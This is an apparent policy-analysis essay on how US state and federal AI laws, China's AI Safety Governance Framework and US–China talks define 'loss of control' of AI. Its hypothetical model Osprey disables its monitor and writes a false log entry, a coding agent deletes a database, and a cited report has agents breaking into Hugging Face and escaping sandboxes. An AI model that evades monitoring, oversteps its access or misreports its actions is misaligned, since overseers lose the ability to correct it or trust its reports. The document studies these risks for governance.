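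SB 53 does not specify who has to lose control, so it is unclear whether a developer must report harm caused later by a model it has published. Suppose a hobbyist downloads Osprey, removes its safeguards and connects it to a delivery drone. Osprey then stops responding to him, and the drone injures a passer-by. The rule on stolen weights does not apply, because the developer had invited everyone to download the weights and the access was therefore authorised. If the hobbyist's loss of control counts, the developer must report the injury when it discovers it, as an incident "pertaining to" one of its models. The developer could reply that it gave up control when it published Osprey and so had none to lose, and the act's wording fits both readings.

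### New York, Illinois and a federal bill

New York's legislators first used wording close to SB 1047's, then replaced it with California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed their Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that the legislature passed in 2025. That version would have required developers to report the theft or "escape" of a model's weights, or a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The act described the behaviour without using the phrase "loss of control".

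The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's four incidents almost word for word. Theft of weights and loss of control now each count only if they result in death or bodily injury, and the act again leaves loss of control undefined. New York also copied much of California's introductory findings, including the sentence warning about catastrophic risks, but cut the end of that sentence, which mentions malfunctions and loss of control. A judge in New York would therefore have even less help interpreting the phrase than one in California.

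New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with California's 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same as California's cap, and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

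Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed version of the bill from before its final passage, lists the same four incidents and gives developers 72 hours to report them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted law's core requirements as substantially the same as those in California and New York. Illinois' main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, which could reveal, before a theft, that a company protects its weights differently from how its framework describes.

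Because the wording is identical, developers can use nearly the same report in three states, but three different offices will have to interpret it. California and Illinois chose their emergency management agencies, while New York chose its financial regulator, to which banks already report computer breaches. Officials used to breaches might read "loss of control" as loss of custody, while emergency planners might think first of a machine that will not stop. This is speculation, and the injury requirement will prevent most disputes.

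Another bill before the U.S. Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would change that. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support. It adapts California's list but removes the injury requirement from two of the four incidents. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, and so would "loss of control of such model", which the bill neither defines nor limits with further conditions.

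| Text | Must a developer report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? | Must it report a loss of control if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) and the RAISE Act before amendment | Yes, if the risk of critical harm has risen | Not under that name, but unrequested autonomous behaviour counts on the same condition |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | No, unless it leads to catastrophic property damage | Only if the model deceived its developer and raised catastrophic risk, or caused catastrophic property damage |
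| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Yes |

The federal bill covers developers losing track of models clearly better than the state laws do. The company whose employee sold Osprey would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, whatever the buyer did with the model. The bill also lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so a company that had assessed Osprey as an online service could not simply rely on that assessment to publish the weights.

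The missing definition is a serious problem when an AI acts against its developers. When the coding agent deletes the database, its developer would have 72 hours to decide whether this was a loss of control, and a wrong decision could cost up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. A cautious company might overwhelm officials with reports of every disobedient answer, while a less cautious one might wait until a model had permanently escaped. Congress could not solve this by borrowing the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, because the news website's 120-word summary would then require a federal report. Using only alternative F, which covers subverting oversight or shutdown, would come closer to capturing the incidents officials need to know about, but it would miss the factory whose staff lost control because of a faulty update.

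Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September he hoped for a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in November. The office of Lori Trahan, a Democrat who supports the bill, said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that means replacing those laws' definitions, the law would keep the undefined phrase but lose the injury requirement that has kept it manageable.

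## China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the spread of weapons knowledge

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework (September 2025) lists "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" as one risk of AI, and AI that escapes human control as another. The first risk covers cases such as a model teaching a terrorist how to make a weapon, which the European code and the American bills put under headings other than loss of control.

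The Chinese word for "loss of control" is *shīkòng* (失控), literally "lose control". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, collects passages from version 2.0 of the framework in Chinese and English. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the entry, finds no established Chinese definition of *shīkòng* for AI. He explains that in ordinary use the word means either that something stops working according to rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it.

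### A technical document with official backing

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. It released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, both during the country's annual cybersecurity week. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided the project. They add that the national emergency response centre for computer security released version 2.0 with TC260, and that the acknowledgments include universities, research laboratories, Alibaba and Huawei. The framework therefore has more official weight than the Singapore Consensus, whose contributors spoke only for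 themselves.

The framework is still not law. Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a note for the law firm Haynes Boone, calls version 1.0 non-binding guidance, and Sheehan and Singer say the same of version 2.0. They compare it to the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, but expect Chinese officials to turn China's framework into binding rules much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the time version 2.0 appeared.

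Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. The framework has five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards expert in China. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The number of users is a poor guide to the danger of spreading weapons knowledge, because one competent terrorist can do as much harm with a model that has forty users as with one that has forty million.

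### From misuse to *shīkòng*

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) placed the danger of weapons knowledge under "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", meaning those with both civilian and military uses. TC260 warned that, with AI, amateurs would need far less skill to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" weapons of mass destruction and missiles. It also warned of cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software flaws to attack "a wide range of potential targets".

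Both warnings closely follow the wording of Biden's 2023 executive order. The order uses the same four verbs in the same sequence, and its next example is also about automated attacks on a wide range of targets. This part of version 1.0 probably draws on the American definition, which weakens the idea that the two governments had different risks in mind.

The order's remaining example is a model that evades human control. TC260 listed a similar risk elsewhere, under ethical risks and near discrimination, and called it "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The English text of version 1.0 uses "loss of control" for a more ordinary fault, listed beside declining performance and interruptions, that misuse or an outside attack might cause in systems such as self-driving cars.

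A year later, TC260 renamed the weapons risk *shīkòng* and rewrote the explanation, but the main remedy hardly changed. Both versions tell developers, in nearly identical words, to exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training. The new label therefore does not seem to reflect a new view of how to address the risk.

Other Chinese experts kept the old label, "misuse". *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security"; Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses *lànyòng* (滥用), or misuse, in its title and introduction to describe terrorists gaining expertise from advanced models. The report comes from the same Tsinghua centre as Li's glossary. Two months before version 2.0, in July 2025, speakers at a conference in Shanghai discussed both risks. According to an English summary in the *Special Edition* by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety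 organisation, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned of weapons "misuse", while the computer scientist Zheng Nanning warned of loss of control over AI that improves itself.

### How a model spreads weapons knowledge

TC260 begins its explanation in version 2.0 with the training data for large models, which is huge and varied and includes the basic theory behind these weapons. Much of that theory is in ordinary textbooks, since the chemistry of nerve agents overlaps with that of pesticides. A model that has learned the theory can explain it to someone who would have given up on the textbook, then answer their questions about what went wrong.

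Retrieval can supply knowledge that the model never learned. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. A law firm might use this to answer questions about its contracts. A terrorist group could connect the same software to a library of scientific papers. The software would find the relevant papers, and the model would explain how they fit together.

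TC260 expects that if extremists learned to design, make and use such weapons, governments' existing control systems would stop working and threats to peace would grow around the world. Those systems include treaties, inspections and export licences, which mostly deal with materials and equipment. Inspectors can't count the people who know how to use these, so the systems work better when few people do.

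Here the knowledge has gone out of control, while the AI system may be working perfectly, like the Osprey that answered questions from a fake vaccine laboratory. English uses "control" in a similar way in "arms control", which diplomats have negotiated for decades. When they say a warhead is under control, they mainly mean that the right government has it and nobody else can get it.

One difficulty with excluding sensitive data is deciding what to exclude. Removing all the theory that might help someone make a weapon would leave a model of little use to chemists. If the developer removed only explicit recipes, a capable model might work out the missing steps from the remaining theory.

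The other difficulty is that a model can retrieve material that was excluded from its training data. Suppose Osprey's developer has removed every paper on a particular nerve agent from the training data, but a user connects Osprey to a chemistry archive that still has them. Osprey can then read the papers when it needs them. Excluding training data therefore addresses only one of the two routes that TC260 describes. To address the other, a company has to filter the documents, the questions or the answers. Version 2.0 recommends guardrails of this kind, which check a model's inputs and outputs.

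Guardrails work best when the company runs the model itself. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the filters and attach any library, and the developer will never see their questions. Filtering the training data still works on a downloaded copy, because the model never learned what the developer left out. It therefore suits China, where many leading companies publish their models. Bengio's report also supports the choice, finding that filtering resists hostile retraining much better than defences added later. But a determined user can still train the model on chemistry textbooks to fill in the missing knowledge.

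Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. In it, TC260 warns that faults in a published model can spread to everything people build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Version 1.0 had already mentioned faults spreading from one model to another, but not criminal use. TC260 proposes assessing more carefully how security flaws spread, a countermeasure Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. It would help with faulty models but would do little to stop criminals from misusing sound ones.

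In the first version of the framework, TC260 told companies to obey export controls when they provide models abroad, and also called for AI technologies to be available to the public as open source. A better assessment would not resolve the tension between these positions, because an export licence does little to restrict a model that anyone in the world can already download.

### Keeping AI under human control

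In its other warning, TC260 describes AI acting against its developers. A sudden leap in intelligence might lead AI to acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 places this risk in a new category of "derivative" risks, which are wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and heavy use of electricity. It lists the weapons risk separately, among the direct risks of using AI.

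Self-awareness is an odd condition to include. Osprey didn't need to be self-aware to disable its monitor and write a false log entry, and an official who waited for signs of self-awareness would have missed the incident. Self-replication and resource acquisition are more useful signs because engineers can test for them.

Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0 addresses this risk by recommending "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A new appendix on trustworthy AI says people should build human control into the critical stages of a system and keep the final authority over decisions. CISS also reports that developers are to test regularly whether a model could get out of control.

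Circuit breakers stop a system after something has gone wrong, while final authority lets a person refuse beforehand. Neither would have prevented the terrorists from learning chemistry, just as cleaner training data would not have stopped Osprey from evading its monitor. Both also have weaknesses. A breaker has to be somewhere the AI cannot reach, because a system that can disable a monitor may disable the breaker too. The finance ministers who signed every budget Osprey wrote had final authority throughout, but they had lost the ability to use it well.

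Version 1.0 of the framework advised government departments and other important users to avoid relying completely on AI for decisions, to record when people overruled it, and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A ministry following this advice would need to keep staff, such as economists, who could do the work without AI. TC260 did not describe such dependence as loss of control, although the 2023 British discussion paper had.

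Version 2.0 also discusses humanity losing influence, though the passages that Sheehan and Singer quote again don't use the word *shīkòng*. TC260 expects AI to reduce the value of labour and the demand for it, and worries that reliance on AI tools could weaken people's capacity for independent study and research. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment starts from a similar loss of wages. But TC260 fears for the stability of "the traditional social order", whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that citizens would lose their leverage over the state, which could happen even if a government protected that order.

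In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 treated the theft of model parameters, one way developers can lose control of a model, mainly as a matter of intellectual property and business secrets. This is narrower than the American state laws, under which it matters whether the theft led to someone's death or injury.

### What the English hides

In Chinese, the noun before *shīkòng* is usually the thing that has gone out of control, as in 汽车失控, "the car went out of control". The speaker doesn't have to mention a driver. The English phrase "loss of control" raises the question of who lost it, and translators have to choose an answer or avoid one. These are the main uses of *shīkòng* and related terms that CISS attributes to version 2.0, with its English versions:

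| Chinese, with a literal translation | English version | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 武器知识、能力失控, weapons knowledge and capabilities out of control | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" | States losing control of proliferation |
| 脱离人类控制, breaking away from human control | "loss of human control" | AI acting against its developers |
| 防范失控, guarding against *shīkòng* | "prevent loss of control" | Mainly AI acting against its developers |
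| 失控风险, *shīkòng* risks (to human survival) | "uncontrolled risks" | AI acting against its developers, but broad enough for weapons |
| 人工智能失控事件, incidents of AI out of control | "incidents where AI loses control" | AI acting against its developers, or an ordinary malfunction |
| 人工智能失控风险, risks of AI out of control | "loss-of-control AI risks" | AI acting against its developers and states losing control of proliferation |
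| 生成内容的可控性, controllability of generated content | "controllability" | None of the four |

In the second row, TC260 describes AI that competes with humans for power, the case most Western readers associate with "loss of control", but the heading uses a more vivid verb, *tuōlí* (脱离, "to break away"), instead of *shīkòng*. The English version therefore makes the two risks look like forms of one concept, although the Chinese headings give them different names. Someone reading only the English could easily conclude that TC260 had deliberately stretched "loss of control" to cover weapons.

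Some other differences are smaller. "Incidents where AI loses control" sounds as if the AI had been in charge. In the Chinese text, the sudden leap in intelligence "cannot be ruled out", while CISS's English uses "may", a slightly stronger claim. The Chinese text also warns of what could happen without effective management of weapons knowledge, but the English reverses the sense with "Without insufficient management". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article for the state newspaper China Daily, has the more accurate "If not effectively governed".

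Readers of Western summaries can also miss a difference in which weapons are covered. Sheehan and Singer refer to the weapons risk as CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but TC260 lists missiles instead of radiological weapons. Instructions for a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, therefore belong in the Western category but not clearly in the Chinese one, and the reverse is true of instructions for guiding a rocket.

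The row on "loss-of-control AI risks" matters most for diplomacy. Under that heading, TC260 wants tighter limits on who may use AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields, and regular tests of whether a model could get out of control. If a Chinese official proposed talks on *shīkòng* with this passage in mind, the agenda could include rules on who may use AI, which might puzzle an American who expected to discuss shutdown tests. This is the best support in the framework for the claim that rivals could agree to the same words and mean different risks, but it is limited because the row also includes tests for loss of control.

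Li proposes his own definition of loss of control: an AI system fails to operate according to human objectives, or people cannot effectively oversee and intervene in it. This definition would exclude the weapons risk, since the Osprey that helped the fake vaccine laboratory would count as under control. Yet directly below the definition, Li lists weapons knowledge as a form of loss of control.

He also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds or equips the group and also helps organise or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. By analogy, the company that trains and runs Osprey would have overall control of it, but not effective control of its decision to disable the monitor. The distinction is real, but it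 might tempt developers to argue that they never controlled anything they had not specifically ordered.

### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

Chinese officials often say that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI Risk Governance Report", 2024), from the government research institute CAICT, quotes a version from China's 2023 initiative that also includes fairness. Version 2.0 of the framework uses the phrase to describe how AI technology should develop. Like *shīkòng*, the word for "controllable", *kěkòng* (可控), doesn't specify who does the controlling.

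The state is probably among the controllers. China's National Security Law of 2015 called for core information technology to be "secure and controllable", long before chatbots that resist shutdown were a concern. In version 2.0 of the framework, guardrails are supposed to ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety" of what a model generates, and compliance means obeying the government's rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the official announcement, in which an official hopes for a "controllable AI development ecosystem". An ecosystem can't be switched off like a single model, but a regulator can license and inspect the companies in it.

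Sheehan and Singer point out that China has made its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. In their reading, version 2.0 reflects a fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control".

But the slogan can't refer only to the state. In version 2.0 it appears beside a warning about threats to human survival and a demand that AI always remain under human control. Version 1.0 made users partly responsible for supervision, and told those in important sectors to ensure that AI operated with human authorisation.

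An AI system can be under one kind of control without the other. If a dissident runs Osprey on her own laptop and it faithfully translates banned books, she controls it and the state does not. Censors would have no objection to a version that never mentioned banned books, even if it resisted shutdown, which would alarm engineers. A foreign government could endorse "controllable AI" in a joint statement and reasonably mean only that engineers should be able to stop it, and the Chinese government could later cite the same words in support of censorship. The same problem arose with "human intent" at Bletchley, where nobody specified whose intent counted.

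Western governments also want power over AI companies. The European AI Office, for example, can restrict a model's access to the market. But the European code defines loss of control separately from this power, while *kěkòng* can cover both government control of companies and human control of AI.

### Is the framework meant for foreigners?

If TC260 wrote mainly for a foreign audience, its warnings might be diplomacy and therefore weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe. Version 1.0 was meant to help implement the 2023 initiative and promote consensus among governments, and both versions came with an official English translation. Jiang's article, in an English-language state newspaper, presents version 2.0 as part of a "China solution" for global AI governance.

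Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think the main audience is domestic. TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before the Chinese government took a different AI initiative to the United Nations. The first version had also already led to Chinese technical standards. The standards seem to be stronger evidence than the release date, because companies have to spend money to meet a standard, while choosing a date costs nothing. An English translation shows that TC260 wanted foreigners to read the framework, but TC260 could still mean what the framework says.

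Chinese commentators took the new material seriously. In a Chinese-language explainer quoted by Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity expert at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes. His examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour. He evidently saw these as separate dangers that might each threaten humanity's existence. According to Jiang, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's own website that the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. A regulator is unlikely to publish commentaries that criticise it, but the ones it publishes show which parts it was happy to emphasise.

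It is less clear how high these risks rank among the nearly thirty in the framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control over very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. An official white paper on arms control raised the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but did not address other ways AI could spread such weapons. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that a standards body's guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned the risks of the most advanced models only briefly. Those guidelines would have been a natural place to explain who should trigger a circuit breaker and when.

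These rankings may already be out of date. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered version 3.0 of the framework on 23 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that China's AI regulator was warning of "loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", a headline that lists the biological danger separately. TC260 has revised its vocabulary or its categories often enough that readers need a document's date, as well as a translation, to know what China means by *shīkòng*.

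## American and Chinese officials and scientists on human control, 2024–2026

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Over the next three years the two countries reached an understanding on nuclear weapons, announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to one American minister, agreed on a rule for military operations. Officials repeatedly spoke of human control, but they did not always mean control over the same thing.

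### Geneva and Peru, 2024

The first round of talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two years later, four people who had attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which limit the advanced chips China can buy. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, recalled that the Chinese regarded misalignment and loss of control as "a bit abstract". He said they naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to restrict a capability.

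Chinese accounts give less detail. Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Talks open window for cooperation*, a China Daily article, that both sides called the meeting "constructive". In the official Chinese summary, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. This supports the part of the American account about export controls, but does not confirm that anyone dismissed runaway AI. The American summary also covered misuse of AI, including by China, so the Americans had not come only to discuss runaway AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting felt more like "setting up the table" than an attempt to agree on anything.

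Even if the American account is right, the two delegations meant the same risk by the phrase. The Chinese officials could hardly have found runaway AI academic without understanding what the Americans meant by it, and they seem to have thought it remote. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published four months later, fits this attitude, since it treated uncontrollable AI as a future risk and listed it under ethics.

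Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Chinese officials were as uninterested in very advanced AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed. He told the Los Angeles Times that China had not fallen behind on purpose, and that leaders of its top laboratories complain about a shortage of computing power. If he is right, Chinese officials had a reason to play down a danger that Washington could use to justify tighter limits on chips, though this is an American negotiator's guess about Chinese motives.

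The turn to export controls changed what the talks were about. American officials restrict chips partly to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, but the Chinese government sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold China back. The American delegation wanted to discuss human control of AI, while the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss who controls the hardware market.

When Sullivan met China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese press release referred to a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. No second round took place under Biden, but he and Xi met in Peru that November and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

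The presidents' agreement is much narrower than keeping AI under control. Suppose a program scans satellite images for missile launches and reports a 90% probability of an attack. A president has eight minutes to decide, trusts the report and orders a strike. The agreement seems to allow this program, because a human made the decision. The Los Angeles Times, however, describes the agreement as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would rule the program out. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that published the glossary of AI risks, calls a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines that both countries could accept.

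The narrow wording also made agreement easier. Each government already knew who could order a nuclear strike and had strong reasons not to change that. Neither had to define AI or describe what losing control of it would involve. But neither can easily check what the other does. China-US Focus, a website of commentary on relations between the two countries, raised this problem about parallel statements on AI in general.

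### Beijing, May 2026

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found it not particularly interested. He said this changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI, though its form was "yet to be determined".

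The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but named no particular risk.

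South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) said that China and the United States were both worried about misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became the main American voice on the talks, called for "guardrails" to keep powerful models away from malign non-state actors, according to The Korea Times' *US Treasury's Bessent to discuss AI, rare earths with China's He* (2026). The concern here is that states will lose control of proliferation. China's 2023 initiative had also asked for cooperation against the same groups.

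Another commentary from Tsinghua CISS uses three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report and recommends starting with misuse by non-state actors, ahead of malfunctions and risks to society as a whole. It describes such misuse as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. This is also the easiest topic for the two governments to discuss, because the culprits belong to neither government and neither side has to admit that its own companies are dangerous.

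### Washington, September 2026

By September runaway AI was back on the agenda, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the Hugging Face platform in July. Before the next summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks. According to the news site Arab48, his examples were uncontrolled behavior by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. The risks he named now included both AI acting against its developers and the spread of dangerous capabilities. He also expected the talks to cover both published models and those that companies keep private.

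Xi told his hosts at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control", wording close to that of the 2023 initiative. Trump had written beforehand that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). He said in the same post that the American guardrail was the Department of Justice (Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*).

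Both governments then published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match almost word for word except in these places:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
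| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The new channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that China "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The spokesperson, whose wording was equally careful in Chinese, neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to the term and continued to say "artificial intelligence".

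The two governments probably agreed on the same thing. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, so both texts cover the same systems. The term could still cause confusion later, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that is far more capable than people at nearly everything. An engineer who joined the American team and understood the word that way could conclude that no "SI incident" had ever happened, even if AI agents had broken into many websites.

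The more important gap is that neither text explains what an incident is. According to Arab48, the White House did not say how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or what kinds of incident it would be used for. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

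Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence at length, but also that they had not spent much time on it. He said the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead (the newspaper Al Bayan carries the remarks). Sullivan said Chinese officials had reacted to American proposals in 2024 with the same suspicion. Each government apparently takes the other's proposals to control AI as proposals to control its own AI.

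On the Chinese side, runaway AI no longer seemed to be just a theoretical concern. Li Yan directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-affiliated think tank. She wrote about the summit in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* ("Xi's visit to the US: the Washington meeting sketches a new outline for Chinese–American coexistence on AI", 2026). Her examples of danger begin with frontier models that break out of their sandboxes, find security flaws on their own to gain access, forge identities and deceive people. She proposes a mechanism for warning of risks and reporting incidents, with red lines for dangerous behaviour.

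Li also reports that Xi proposed in the meeting that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and malicious use of AI, which differs from his public remarks about human control. Both governments therefore had at least two risks in mind by September, and they were roughly the same two. This counts against the idea that the two countries used the same phrase for different dangers, although an article by a state-affiliated scholar is weaker evidence than an official definition would be.

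### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release at their next summit. They would also compare methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", he said in remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

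Bessent's phrase sounds like Xi's "under human control", but it could mean more. The finance minister who relies on Osprey can switch it off at any time, but her judgment is not in command of the budget. A government that took Bessent's words literally would have to worry about humanity losing influence as well as machines resisting shutdown. He probably did not mean that much, because he was talking about how to test models.

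Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi again called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and AI, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

The Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for relations in general. The American government had not yet released its own summary when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the AI dialogue that both governments had scheduled for November, or whether the presidents' conversation replaced it.

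The most specific result came from a television interview the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of the rule: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

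The two forms of the rule cover very different cases. Suppose a drone patrolling the Taiwan Strait identifies a boat as hostile and fires on it without human approval. This breaks the first form because firing is a military decision. A single shot is hardly a major operation, so the second form allows it, even though it might start a war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

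The rule also did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese government may understand it in a third way, or may not regard it as an agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The machine would then in effect make the decisions, even with a human involved in each one.

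VOA discusses the military agreement alongside an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". No summit text from 2024 to 2026 addresses this kind of loss of human influence. Officials discussed nuclear weapons, terrorists and runaway agents, not a gradual handover, which would give presidents nothing to announce.

Meanwhile, the old dispute over hardware continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. The same day, a Chinese spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered a question about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The news outlet Yicai quoted her objecting to dividing the field by ideology or forming closed and exclusive circles.

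### Why scientists could define the term

In July 2025, scientists from China and Western countries met in Shanghai at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, were among the signatories of the resulting statement. It describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with catastrophic risks for humanity. The wording closely follows the first half of the definition in the 2025 edition of Bengio's report.

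"Loss of control" here covers AI acting against its developers, but not stolen model weights, the spread of weapons knowledge or a ministry's dependence on a model that still follows instructions. The scientists wanted governments to require safety assurances from developers and to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify. Both proposals address the risk that a system might escape.

The scientists who met in Shanghai had some advantages over diplomats. They read the same papers, and the definition of loss of control already existed. They had also come because they took the danger seriously. Governments cannot choose their counterparts for their opinions, so talks between them may include officials who find runaway AI abstract.

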